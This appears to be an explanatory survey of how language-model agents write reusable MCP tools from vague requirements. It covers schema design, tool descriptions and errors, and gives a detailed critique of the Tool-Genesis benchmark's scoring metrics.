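# How reliably language-model agents write reusable tools from underspecified requirements

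## What it means for an agent to write its own tool

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up a train time or query a database, it needs a surrounding program that runs code for it. A language-model agent is a model that runs in a loop with such a program. The model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. A tool is code that the agent can call by name, with arguments, to get a result.

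Human developers wrote nearly all of the tools that early agents used. Since 2023, researchers have also had agents write their own tools. In the most demanding version of this task, the agent starts with only a requirement, which is a plain-language statement of what the tools should make possible. A requirement is underspecified when it leaves open choices that change how a correct tool must look or behave, as short requirements usually do.

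### The parts of a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard through which programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page for tools, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`. It takes one argument, `location`, a string that holds a city name or a zip code. The tool's name, its arguments and their types make up its signature. The standard also requires a schema, which is a machine-checkable description of the arguments, written in JSON Schema. A program can use the schema to reject a call that leaves out `location` or puts a number there. A tool's interface is everything a caller relies on: the signature, the schema, a description in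 English, the form of the result and the behaviour on errors. Its implementation is the code that runs when a call arrives.

The agent's application sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and input schema of each tool it offers. The application passes these to the model. If the model selects the weather tool, it outputs the tool's name and a value for `location`, such as New York. The application sends both to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool's code and returns the result (72°F, partly cloudy), which the application passes to the model. Because the listing doesn't include the code, the model must rely on the name, description and schema, and a misleading description can cause an incorrect call even when the code is correct.

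A failed tool call returns one of two kinds of error. A call to a tool that does not exist, or a malformed request, produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely do much about. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with an error flag and a message. In the specification's example, the tool rejects a departure date and returns a message that the date must be in the future, along with the current date. A model can use that message to correct the date and try again. Whoever writes the tool has to decide which inputs to reject and what the message should contain.

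The same page includes a second weather tool, `get_weather_data`, and the two tools illustrate underspecification. The first returns a few lines of text with the temperature in Fahrenheit. The second returns separate fields for temperature, conditions and humidity, with the temperature in Celsius. Both satisfy a request for the current weather in a city, but a program built to read one tool's output will fail on the other's.

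An agent writing a tool must also decide how to keep track of state between calls, which a request for "a way to fill a shopping cart" leaves open. The July 2026 revision of the standard dropped sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so every request now stands alone and a server cannot infer from the connection which cart a caller means. The specification recommends having one tool create a cart and return an identifier, which a second tool then takes as an argument.

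Real interfaces are larger. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tool creation, reproduces the schema of a working server for Airbnb listings. The server has two tools, one to search listings and one to fetch a listing's details. The search tool alone takes twelve arguments. Only the location is required, and an optional Google Maps place identifier overrides it when a caller supplies both. An agent asked simply to make Airbnb searchable could write a serviceable tool with five arguments and no such rule.

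### A tool is more than a saved script

Agents write a great deal of code without making any tools. The model usually writes a short program for the current request, runs it, reads the output and never uses the program again. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an Amazon agent that diagnoses warehouse alarms. Each time a step recurred, the agent reread the same instruction, rediscovered the same data layout and wrote similar code again. This was slow, and the results varied from run to run.

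A reusable tool has to work on inputs its author has not seen, whereas a script only has to work on one input that its author can see. *CRAFT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with a stem-and-leaf table, which lists numbers by their tens and units digits. The task was to find the smallest number in the table. A program written on the spot took the smallest leaf in each row and crashed on a row with no leaves. A stored function for finding the lowest value in any such table, which took the table and the names of its two columns as arguments, returned the correct answer, 22. The example shows the difference clearly, although Yuan and colleagues chose it to favour their own system.

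Whether a tool can be reused depends on its interface as well as its code. Its arguments must be general, with anything that varies between uses supplied from outside the code. Alarm thresholds differ between Amazon's sites, for example, and the tools read them at run time, so one library can serve several warehouses. If the agent had written the thresholds into the code, each site would have needed its own copy. The interface must also stay the same when the code behind it changes, because prompts, agents and other tools depend on it. Kujanpää and colleagues can replace one version of a tool with another, or return to an earlier one, without retraining the agent that calls it.

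Errors also need a fixed meaning. In the Amazon system, a tool returns "no data" only when measurements are missing, while an exception makes the agent fall back to writing its own code. If a tool returned "false" in both cases, the logs would show no errors, and the agent would treat a missing measurement as a finding.

### The early systems

Three of the early tool-making systems appeared in May 2023. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a strong model three examples of one kind of problem, such as ordering five objects from a list of clues, and asked it for a single Python function to solve them. The model then tested the function by writing calls to it for three more examples. If a test failed, the model rewrote the calls but never the function. The system saved the function with the sample calls, so that a cheaper model could follow the samples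 to turn a new question into a call and use the function to solve it.

With tools written by GPT-4, the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 100% on scheduling meetings and from 66.4% to 79.7% on the ordering problems. Making the tools was harder than using them. Across six kinds of problem, GPT-4 produced a function that passed the check in 25 of 30 attempts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 15 of 30. Cai and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed mainly because its functions were not general enough and might work only on the examples it had seen.

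*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) put GPT-4 in the video game Minecraft with basic control functions, no solved examples, and the broad aim of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 proposed its own tasks and wrote a program for each. It ran the program in the game and revised it for up to four rounds, using error messages and the game's responses. Once a second instance of GPT-4 judged the task complete, Voyager stored the program under a description of what it did. For later tasks, it fetched the five closest matches. The prompt asked for generic, reusable functions.

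In a new world with four new goals, Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts with its library and in eleven of twelve without it. The library mostly made Voyager faster. Making a diamond pickaxe took an average of 19 rounds of prompting with the library and 36 without it. Wang and colleagues call the stored programs skills, though they are tools in the sense above. In later work, "skill" more often means a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

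*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023), the third system, made a new tool for every problem and did not reuse it on the next. ChatGPT first wrote a general function and then, in a separate step, wrote the code that called it with the problem's numbers. The researchers tested reuse separately, on 300 questions in groups of three that shared a method. Accuracy was 63.0% when the model made a new tool for each question, and 78.3% when a correct tool from one question was reused for the other two. Part of that gain must come from selection, because the researchers passed on only tools that had already worked.

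Another of their experiments varied how much ChatGPT was told about the tool it needed. It solved 63.8% of a set of unusual problems with no help, 67.2% with a hint about what the tool should do, and 75.7% with further hints about its possible inputs and outputs. Most of the improvement came with the input and output hints, but it may not come entirely from clearer specification, since a list of the right inputs also gives away some of the solution.

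CRAFT built its library in advance. GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from a dataset with known answers, and the system discarded the incorrect solutions, rewrote the rest as general functions, verified those and removed duplicates. A model could later retrieve functions from the library by comparing a new problem with their names and descriptions. The toolsets cost about $2,500 in total to build. Yuan and colleagues presented CRAFT as a remedy for CREATOR, whose tools they considered unverified and not reusable.

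Researchers seem to mean different things by "reusable." In a comparison of earlier work, Xia and colleagues credit CREATOR with reusable tools but not the system by Cai and colleagues, which is designed to use one function for many questions. A reusable tool can be one that works on the next question of the same type or one that works on a different task, and a claim about one kind of reuse is weak evidence for the other.

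None of the four systems started from a written requirement for a tool. CRAFT and the system built by Cai and colleagues used solved problems instead, CREATOR used the single problem at hand, and Voyager used the game. An answer key settles many unstated choices, because a function based on a misreading of the question gives the wrong answer and the system can discard it. It does little to settle what a function is called, what arguments it takes or how it handles errors. These functions had no outside callers who relied on the interface alone, and the model that used a function could read its code.

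Some later designs pair a tool's code with a description or schema. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) compares how several systems store their tools. CRAFT and the later TroVE store a Python function with a written description. The paper's own system, SMITH, trains a model to write the function and a JSON schema together and then to call the tool through that schema.

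### How much the later settings supply

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from three later settings, which differ in how much of the tool's interface is fixed in advance. In one, described in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), an agent called ToolMaker turns the code published with a scientific paper into a callable tool. The other two are Amazon's alarm system and Tool-Genesis.

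| Setting | What the agent receives | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaker (Wölflein and colleagues) | A short task description, a link to a code repository, and the list of arguments with an example value for each | How to install the software, and the function that performs the task |
| Amazon's alarm system (Kujanpää and colleagues) | A fixed signature, a written procedure, recorded runs against live data, and labelled cases | The code that queries the data and reaches the verdict |
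| Tool-Genesis (Xia and colleagues) | A requirement in prose | Which tools to offer, their names, arguments and schemas, and all of the code |

ToolMaker produced correct tools for 80% of its 15 tasks. One complete run of Amazon's deployed method has a 94.5% probability (pass@1) of producing a tool that passes every scoring test. These results don't establish whether Amazon's agent is the better toolmaker, or whether either agent would do as well from a prose requirement.

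An Amazon tool returns one of three verdicts (true, false or no data), and the agent can try each draft on labelled cases before anyone scores it. The hard part is finding the right field in a database and handling odd values correctly. ToolMaker has to get unfamiliar research software running from one example call, with no reference answers, and then judge whether the output looks plausible. Neither agent chooses its tool's interface, so neither rate measures how well an agent would choose one. In Tool-Genesis, an agent can go wrong before it writes any code, by offering the wrong set of tools.

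The models also differ, since ToolMaker ran on GPT-4o and Amazon's pipeline ran on the newer GLM-4.7. But even with the same model, changing what the agent receives can change the pass rate a lot. GLM-4.7 reached a pass@1 of 75.7% when given only the written procedure for Amazon's 44 decision steps, and 84.9% when also given the recorded runs, without repairing failed drafts in either case.

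## From a written requirement to signatures and schemas

Suppose a user gives an agent this requirement: "Let an agent find places to stay on Airbnb and compare them." The sentence leaves out dates, guests, prices and what a comparison should contain, and the agent has to settle these before the code can work. The Airbnb server that Xia and colleagues reproduce shows how one human developer settled them, though another could reasonably have chosen differently at almost every step.

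### The decisions behind two lodging tools

The agent first decides how many tools to offer. On the real server, neither `airbnb_search` nor `airbnb_listing_details` compares anything, so the model using them has to fetch each candidate and do the comparison itself.

At least three other designs would satisfy the requirement:

- A third tool, `compare_stays`, could take several identifiers and return prices, ratings and cancellation terms side by side. Every row would then use the same dates and guests, which a model making five separate calls could get wrong. The drawback is that the tool's author decides in advance which features are worth comparing.
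- A single search tool could return full details for every listing. This saves calls, but the model has to read a lot of text about places it will never consider.
- The server could store a shortlist and return an identifier for it, so that the user can come back to it the next day. Model Context Protocol advises the author of such a tool to put the storage period in its description, where the model can see it before creating anything.

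The standard recommends that tool names be unique within a server and have 1 to 128 characters, using only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. The name `search` meets these conditions, but an agent connected to a lodging server and a map server might have two tools with that name, and its application would need to add prefixes to tell them apart. The `airbnb_` prefix makes a clash less likely, though it would become misleading if the tool later covered other sites.

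Some of the search tool's arguments, such as the location, dates and price range, follow from the requirement to compare places to stay. The tool also takes a `cursor`, which a caller uses to request the next page of results, and an option to ignore robots.txt, a file in which a website lists pages that automated programs should avoid. These two come from the way the server gets its data. No one could infer them from the requirement, so an agent that designs the interface before looking at the data source will probably miss them.

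The search tool also has separate counts for adults, children, infants and pets. The pet count lets a caller rule out places that refuse dogs, which a simpler, single `guests` argument would not. All four counts have the type `number`, which allows fractions such as 2.5, whereas `integer` would allow only whole numbers.

The agent then decides which arguments to require. A search requires only `location`, and a details call requires only `id`. Dates are optional in both, which suits browsing. An agent designing the tools for comparing stays might require dates, because prices are hard to compare without them.

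Whoever writes a tool has to decide what happens when the caller leaves out an optional argument. The Airbnb schema gives no defaults, so a caller can't tell whether a search without `adults` assumes one adult or two. JSON Schema has a `default` keyword, but it only documents a value, and the server's code still has to apply it. If the two lodging tools applied different defaults, the same listing could have one price in the search results and another on its details page.

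The rule that the place identifier, `placeId`, overrides `location` is awkward, because a caller who already has the exact place must still supply a second description of it for the tool to ignore. A better schema would require at least one of the two:

```json
"anyOf": [
  {"required": ["location"]},
  {"required": ["placeId"]}
]
```

The developer may not have had this option, because Model Context Protocol (2026) did not allow every keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema in input schemas until its July revision. Its accepted proposal for that change lists `anyOf` among the keywords to be allowed. The arguments as a whole must still form an object, meaning a set of named values.

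### Results and errors

The printed Airbnb schema describes only the tools' inputs. An agent working from the requirement would also have to decide whether a search returns text or separate fields, whether a price covers one night or the whole stay, and whether each result includes the listing's identifier. Without the identifier, a caller would have no obvious way to use the details tool.

An MCP tool can specify these decisions in an optional `outputSchema`. If a tool has one, Model Context Protocol requires the server to return structured results that conform to it and recommends that the client check them. The structured result can be any JSON value, so a search tool can return a plain list of listings. The server should also send the same data as text for older clients.

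Few popular MCP servers seem to provide schemas for their results. *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey of source code, covered 22 servers. Eighteen returned only text, and ten of those converted the data into prose, Markdown or a similar format. Three sent structured data along with the text. The last, Supabase's database server, had output schemas in its code, but a shared library removed them before any client could see them. The survey picked servers to illustrate different approaches, so these figures are not estimates for MCP servers in general. Still, an agent that imitates well-known servers will find few result schemas to copy.

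A tool definition has no separate field for errors. The agent has to choose what happens when the city doesn't exist, when checkout comes before check-in, or when Airbnb blocks the request. Each case needs its own error, because a model that received an empty list every time would infer that the town has nowhere to stay. The description is the only place to explain an error that a caller needs to know about in advance.

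### What the code's author can lose

Xia and colleagues express tool creation as two predictions. Let *x* be the requirement, *s* the schema and *e* the executable code. Here *s* covers the whole set of tools: it is a list in which each tool has a name, a typed set of parameters and a description in English. The probability of producing a particular schema and implementation is then

P(s, e | x) = P(s | x) · P(e | s)

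The first factor covers the choice of interface, including the number of tools. The second covers writing the code once the interface exists. By the chain rule of probability, the second factor should be P(e | s, x), because the code could depend on the requirement as well as the schema. Leaving out *x* amounts to assuming that the schema contains everything in the requirement that matters to the code.

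If that assumption is false, the missing information can't be recovered. The requirement (x) influences the code (e) only through the schema (s), so the code can't contain more information about the requirement than the schema does. In information theory, this is written I(x; e) ≤ I(x; s), where I is the amount of information two things share.

Suppose the user had added that the travellers budget in pounds. The Airbnb schema describes `maxPrice` as "Maximum price for the stay" and names no currency. A programmer who sees only the schema might treat 900 as dollars. The code would run and return real listings, but the price filter would be wrong. Adding "in pounds, for the whole stay, including fees" to the description would prevent this.

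The equation is a simplification. In the simplest setting in Tool-Genesis, a model generates the schema and the code in a single pass, so it may still draw on the requirement when it writes the code. The loss is certain when one agent designs the interface and another implements it, or when someone later rewrites the code from the schema alone. The model that calls the tool is not given the original requirement either.

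Xia and colleagues test the second factor in two ways. First, the model writes code for the human-made reference schema, which separates coding ability from interface design. Second, it writes code for its own predicted schema, so any mistakes in the interface carry over. But the reference schema can also leave things out. In the Airbnb example, even a perfect programmer would have to guess the currency and the form of the results.

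### What JSON Schema can check

JSON Schema can express only some of the rules that matter to the lodging tools.

| Rule | Can JSON Schema check it? |
|---|---|
| A search needs a location or a place identifier | Yes, with `anyOf` |
| The number of adults is a whole number, at least 1 | Yes, with `integer` and `minimum` |
| Results come in order of price or rating | Yes, with `enum`, a list of permitted values |
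| A caller can't write `checkIn` in place of `checkin` | Yes, if the schema forbids unknown arguments |
| Checkout is later than check-in | No. It can check how each date is written but can't compare the two |
| The maximum price is in pounds | No. It can only check that the price is a number |
| A search never reserves a room | No |
| A search comes before a request for details | No |
| Leaving out `pets` means that there are no pets | No |

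The misspelled argument is easy to overlook because JSON Schema allows unknown arguments unless a schema sets `additionalProperties` to false, which the Airbnb schema doesn't. A call with `checkIn` can therefore pass validation, and the search may run without a check-in date and return prices for the wrong nights.

A different interface can let the schema enforce some of the other rules. If the tool takes a separate `currency` argument with a list of permitted codes, the caller has to choose one. If `pets` is required, no one has to interpret its absence. These changes make calls longer, and a caller can still put a dollar amount next to "GBP", but the choice is at least visible in the call.

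MCP lets authors attach annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, including its side effects. The annotations on both Airbnb tools are empty. Even when annotations are filled in, a client must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server, because nothing forces the code to match them.

Giving a model these rules as a schema may not help it more than giving it the same rules in prose. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the information. They wrote one master specification for each tool and generated a prose version and a JSON Schema version from it. In a third condition, the model received the schema and, after an invalid call, a structured message about the field that was wrong.

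The agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to solve a software problem using logs, performance data, configuration files and a small codebase. The study used eight tasks, three random seeds and one very small model, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. It produced 276 scored runs, with these averages per run:

| | Prose | JSON Schema | Schema with diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
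| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that didn't advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schema cut invalid calls by about a third, but unhelpful calls rose by slightly more than invalid ones fell. Perhaps many of the invalid calls would have been unhelpful even if written correctly, and the schema only helped the model write them correctly. The diagnostics made no measurable difference.

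Because the model never solved a task, the study can't show whether better-formed calls lead to more completed tasks. A larger model might use an error message that this one ignored. The result does support the narrower point that a call can be valid without being useful, and that a schema directly helps only with validity.

### What the description has to carry

Whatever the schema can't express has to go into the description, and tool authors often leave it out. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for finding such gaps in the documentation of tools for language-model agents. In one example, a map-search tool rejects any query of 100 characters or more, but its documentation doesn't mention the limit, so an agent learns of it only when a call fails. A schema could have expressed this rule with `maxLength`.

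Their second example is a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. A user asked for papers from 2020, and the tool returned one from 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for publication dates, but the tool's documentation left it out, so the agent just added "2020" to its search words. No schema would have caught this error, because the query is a valid string with or without the syntax. Once the researchers added the syntax to the documentation, the agent wrote the query correctly and got a paper from 2020.

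To find faults like this without an answer key, ToolFuzz generates groups of requests that mean the same thing, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA". It flags a group when the agent makes different calls, the tool returns different results, and the answers also differ from a language model's predictions. The map tool found no grocery stores for the first wording and ten supermarkets for the second. The method still needs a human check, because Milev and colleagues confirmed 622 of the 1,156 flagged requests as real errors and rejected the rest.

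A model then rewrote the documentation of three sets of tools, using the failed requests as evidence. As a control, GPT-4o rewrote the same documentation without seeing any failures. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini attempted file-management and GitHub tasks with each version.

| Tools | Original documentation | Rewritten without failures | Rewritten with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
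| File management | 22.2% | 30.1% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

The failures helped in all three cases. But most of the improvement for the file-management tools came from rewriting alone, which suggests the original text was unclear as well as incomplete. Even with the best documentation, the agent failed about two-thirds of the file tasks.

Descriptions on public MCP servers have similar gaps. For *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 servers in March 2025 and used GPT-4o-mini to help compare tool descriptions with the underlying code. They counted 3,449 cases in which a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 in which it omitted what the tool returns, 1,285 in which it left parameters undescribed, and 773 in which it omitted side effects. They didn't run the tools, so the counts depend on how accurately the model analyzed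 the code.

The most common fault was a repeated tool name (7,894 cases). This is less serious than it sounds because MCP calls for unique names only within a server.

These figures also bear on Tool-Genesis, whose reference tools come from the same kinds of public directories, although Xia and colleagues filtered them for clarity and checked that they ran. A human-made interface is evidence of what one developer found workable. An agent that departs from it may have made a better choice, which a score based on similarity to the reference would penalize.

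Wang and colleagues also measured how descriptions affect a model's choice of tool. They took ten servers, wrote descriptions that were good or poor in one respect at a time, and gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 requests. Random identifiers replaced the tool names, so the model had to rely on the descriptions. A clear account of what the tool does and when to use it raised the tool's selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9%, and completeness from 8.4% to 14.3%. Conciseness had little effect. The clear account had an even larger effect when the requests were short and vague.

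In a second test, the model chose among five real servers that did the same job, after the researchers had improved the description of one. It picked the improved server 72% of the time. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, but they don't report how often the model picked that server with its original description, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both tests measure only which tool the model chooses, and a model can choose the right tool and then call it wrongly.

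### When to call a tool and what it leaves behind

Some rules concern several tools at once. A model can know how to call `airbnb_listing_details` and still be unable to use it because it doesn't yet have the identifier it needs. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes each tool with a contract that lists its preconditions (what must be available before the call), its effects (what the call makes available or changes), a risk level and, optionally, a cost.

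On the lodging server, a search needs a place (its precondition) and produces listing identifiers (its effect). A details call needs a listing identifier as its precondition. A program could use these contracts to hide the details tool until a search has supplied an identifier.

Babu and Iyer tested whether language models could work out such contracts for 100 synthetic tools, mainly for calendars, email and files. They gave the models progressively more information. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found, and has a maximum of 1.

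| Information given | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Also the input and output schema | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Also short documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The schema made preconditions almost trivial to identify, presumably because they largely match the required arguments. Effects became slightly harder to identify as the models received more information. In Babu and Iyer's example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, while the benchmark's answer was an event identifier, which the next tool needs. Both answers are reasonable, and Babu and Iyer acknowledge that the right label depends on the chosen level of detail.

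The difference matters when a program acts on the contracts. In a test with 283 steps, a filter used contracts inferred by Claude Opus 4.8 to choose which tool to show an agent next. With contracts based on schemas or documentation, the filter offered the correct tool in 84.1% of steps. With contracts based on execution traces, which record what was available before and after each call, it offered the correct tool in every step. The traces came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

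In a final test on 102 tasks with simulated tools, Babu and Iyer used contracts inferred from both documentation and traces. Agents succeeded on 98.0% of tasks when the filter used these contracts, 99.0% when it used hand-written ones, and 77.5% when the agents saw all 100 tools at once. The simulation left out the failures, permissions and irreversible actions that real tools have.

An agent that has just written a tool has no traces of its use, but it has an advantage over the models in this study, which had to work out how other people's tools fit together. An agent that designs both lodging tools knows that the second needs an identifier from the first. It can make `id` a required field in every search result and say in the description that `airbnb_listing_details` takes that value.

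## How inferred interfaces and implementations are scored

Tool-Genesis scores an agent's server against a reference server that a human developer published. Its four levels of scoring measure whether the agent's server starts, whether its interface resembles the reference, whether its tools return the same results, and whether another agent can complete tasks with them.

### Servers, tasks and tests

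Xia and colleagues collected MCP servers in August and September 2025 from public directories, GitHub and Hugging Face. They removed servers that had malformed tool lists or failed to run within three tries. They then kept one server from each group with very similar schemas, which left 121. A language model read the remaining tool lists and flagged servers that needed outside credentials or a demanding sandbox. The final set has 86 servers with 508 tools.

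A language model then read each server's schemas and wrote tasks for its tools. A second model scored the tasks from 1 to 5 for quality, realism, verifiability and stability, and only tasks that scored above 3 on every measure stayed in the set. An agent attempted each task with the real server, and a judge model discarded incomplete or wasteful attempts. The 2,150 tasks take an average of six steps and three different tools.

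The researchers also turned these attempts into unit tests by saving the tool name, inputs and output of each call that could be replayed. Where the calls did not cover a tool well enough, a language model wrote more tests from the reference schema, including some that paired invalid inputs with the expected type of error. Three reviewers spent two weeks checking the servers, tasks and 9,441 tests. They agreed closely on which items to accept or reject (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.85).

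The tasks and tests both come from the reference servers. In many tests, the expected output is what one developer's code returned for one set of arguments. The reviewers could confirm that a test fits the reference tool, but a different result may still be correct.

### Format and launch

The first level has two scores. Compliance is the share of servers that return a readable list of tools in the required format. For the launch score, the benchmark starts each server three times, records the share of launches in which the server responds (2/3 if it responds twice), and averages these shares over all the servers.

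By these definitions, compliance can't be far above the launch score, because a server has to run before it can return a list. Yet when Gemini 3 Flash wrote its servers in a single pass, Xia and colleagues recorded a compliance of 0.872 and a launch score of 0.140. Even if every compliant server had started only once in three tries, the launch score would have been at least 0.29. The researchers presumably checked the list the model wrote without starting the server, in which case compliance would show only that a model can write a valid schema.

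### Interface match

The second level, Schema-F1, compares the agent's tools with the reference tools. The benchmark turns each tool's name and arguments into a string and passes it to an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that similar texts usually get similar lists. It then pairs the agent's tools with the reference tools to maximize total similarity, using each tool at most once. A pair counts as a match if its similarity reaches a fixed threshold.

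If *m* pairs match, the score for one server is

precision = *m* / number of predicted tools

recall = *m* / number of reference tools

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent writes the two lodging tools and adds a third that compares places to stay. If the first two match the reference, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If the agent instead writes one search tool that returns full details, and that tool matches the reference search tool, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. Both designs lose points, although both satisfy the requirement.

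Xia and colleagues don't report the threshold. If it is low, unrelated tools might match because JSON schemas share many words, such as "type", "properties" and "string". If it is high, writing `city` in place of `location` might prevent a match. The score can still rank models, but it is hard to say how good an interface with a score of 0.9 is.

The comparison also leaves out the tool's description and the form of its results. Wang and colleagues found that descriptions strongly affect which tool a model selects, but an agent could write misleading descriptions and still get a perfect Schema-F1.

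The scoring may also ignore the ends of long schemas. The benchmark uses a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. By default, the model ignores any text after the first 256 word pieces, according to its model card, as quoted by luciancap001 in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512* on Hugging Face. By a rough count, the Airbnb search tool's arguments exceed this limit if the string includes their descriptions. The string lists arguments alphabetically, so the price limits and the list of required arguments would probably be ignored.

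A more serious problem is that Schema-F1 seems to depend on whether the server starts, although Xia and colleagues describe it as independent of running the code. In all 28 rows of their main results, Schema-F1 is no higher than the launch score. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a single-pass Schema-F1 of 0.116 and a launch score of 0.140. If servers that don't start get zero, those that did start averaged about 0.83, and the low Schema-F1 would mostly reflect failed launches rather than poor interface design.

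For most models, the same calculation gives about 0.9. That is surprisingly high, since two human developers would rarely design such similar tools independently. Either the threshold is lenient or the requirements reveal much of the interface.

### Unit tests

At the third level, the benchmark calls the agent's tools and compares each result with the stored one. The score for a test is

½ × key overlap + ½ × text similarity

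Key overlap is an F1 score for the field names in the two results and ignores their values. Text similarity compares embeddings of the full results and can't fall below zero.

Suppose the reference weather tool returns this:

```json
{"temperature": 22.5, "conditions": "Partly cloudy", "humidity": 65}
```

Other tools could get these scores:

| Result | Key overlap | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
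| Same keys, but every value is wrong | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Correct values, but all three keys have other names | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Correct keys and values, with wind speed added | 0.86 | 0.43 to 0.93 |
| A correct sentence in plain English | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

A tool that returns only wrong values under the expected keys never scores lower than one that returns all the correct values under different keys.

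The text similarity probably doesn't correct for this, because embeddings poorly capture small changes that reverse or falsify a statement. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could pick out the right text when the choice depended on numbers. Their average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences had a similarity of 0.98 even though one was negated.

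MiniLM, the embedding model in Tool-Genesis, may handle numbers better than most. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between numbers depended more on their written form than on their size, and MiniLM was one of the five exceptions. But sensitivity to size could make the penalty even smaller for a tool that returns a price of 119 when the correct price is 120.

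Lists cause another problem, because an item's position in the list is part of the key for each of its fields, as in `results[0].price`. If the reference search returns five listings and the agent's tool returns ten with the same fields, half of the agent's keys are extra and the key overlap falls to 0.67, even though the requirement may not have said how many results to return.

The formula for key overlap also assumes that the reference result is JSON. Xia and colleagues call this the common case and give no rule for other results. The survey in *Structured Content vs Content* found that many MCP servers return prose or Markdown, and it isn't clear how the benchmark scores those results.

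### How a test reaches the right tool

A stored test contains the reference tool's name and arguments. An agent's tool may have a different name, and it may take `city` where the test supplies `location`. The benchmark needs a way to translate the call, which would otherwise fail before the tool's code runs.

Perhaps the benchmark reuses the pairs from Schema-F1 to find the tool, but it would still have to translate the arguments. Xia and colleagues don't explain this in the paper or on the project page, and the project page has no mention of released code or data. The best unit-test average in the main results is 0.448, which would be hard to reach if every name had to match by luck. There is probably some translation, or the requirements reveal the names.

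The missing rule affects what the unit tests measure. If names must match, a low score could mean the code is bad or only that the agent chose different names. If a language model translates the calls, its mistakes also affect the score.

### Soft and hard scores

The benchmark reports a soft and a hard unit-test score for each model, and Xia and colleagues define the difference in three ways:

- In the main text, the scores are the fraction of *tools* that pass under relaxed criteria and under strict ones, with the strict criteria covering boundary cases and invalid inputs.
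- In the appendix on metrics, they are average scores with no pass mark. The soft score covers the standard tests, and the hard score adds the boundary and invalid ones.
- In a later appendix, they are the rates at which *tool calls* pass under a permissive and a strict rule for matching results.

The three definitions can give very different scores. If a tool scores 0.7 on every test, the second definition gives it 0.7, while the other two give it 0 or 1, depending on a pass mark that the paper doesn't state.

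The published figures don't show which definition of the hard score applies. In the main results, Qwen3-8B scored 0.243 (soft) and 0.121 (hard) with a test-and-repair loop. In the section on fine-tuning, the same untuned model in the same kind of loop scored 0.307 (soft) and 0.456 (hard). A stricter rule applied to the same tests can't raise a score, so the higher hard score in the second pair fits only the definition that adds tests, and only if the added tests were easier. Some figures also contradict each other. For example, the text gives Gemini 3 Flash a hard score of 0.726 with the loop, but the main table gives 0.255.

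### Task success

At the fourth level, an agent running on Qwen3-14B attempts each task twice, once with the generated tools and once with the reference tools. A language model scores each attempt from 0 to 1. Because the agent is the same in both attempts, a difference between the two scores should come mainly from the tools.

This level is the fairest to unusual designs because Qwen3-14B reads whatever names and descriptions the server provides. A tool called `find_stays` can be as useful as one called `airbnb_search`. The tasks still favour the reference tools somewhat, because a model wrote the tasks after reading the reference schemas.

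To combine the two scores for a task, Xia and colleagues print this formula (with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero):

success = (1 − reference score) / (1 − generated score)

It is supposed to show how close the generated tools come to the reference tools. A simple ratio, the generated score divided by the reference score, would do this. The printed formula often doesn't:

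| Reference score | Generated score | Printed formula | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined |

When the reference tools are perfect, the generated tools score zero, even if they are also perfect, because zero divided by the tiny constant is still zero. When both sets fail completely, the generated set gets full marks.

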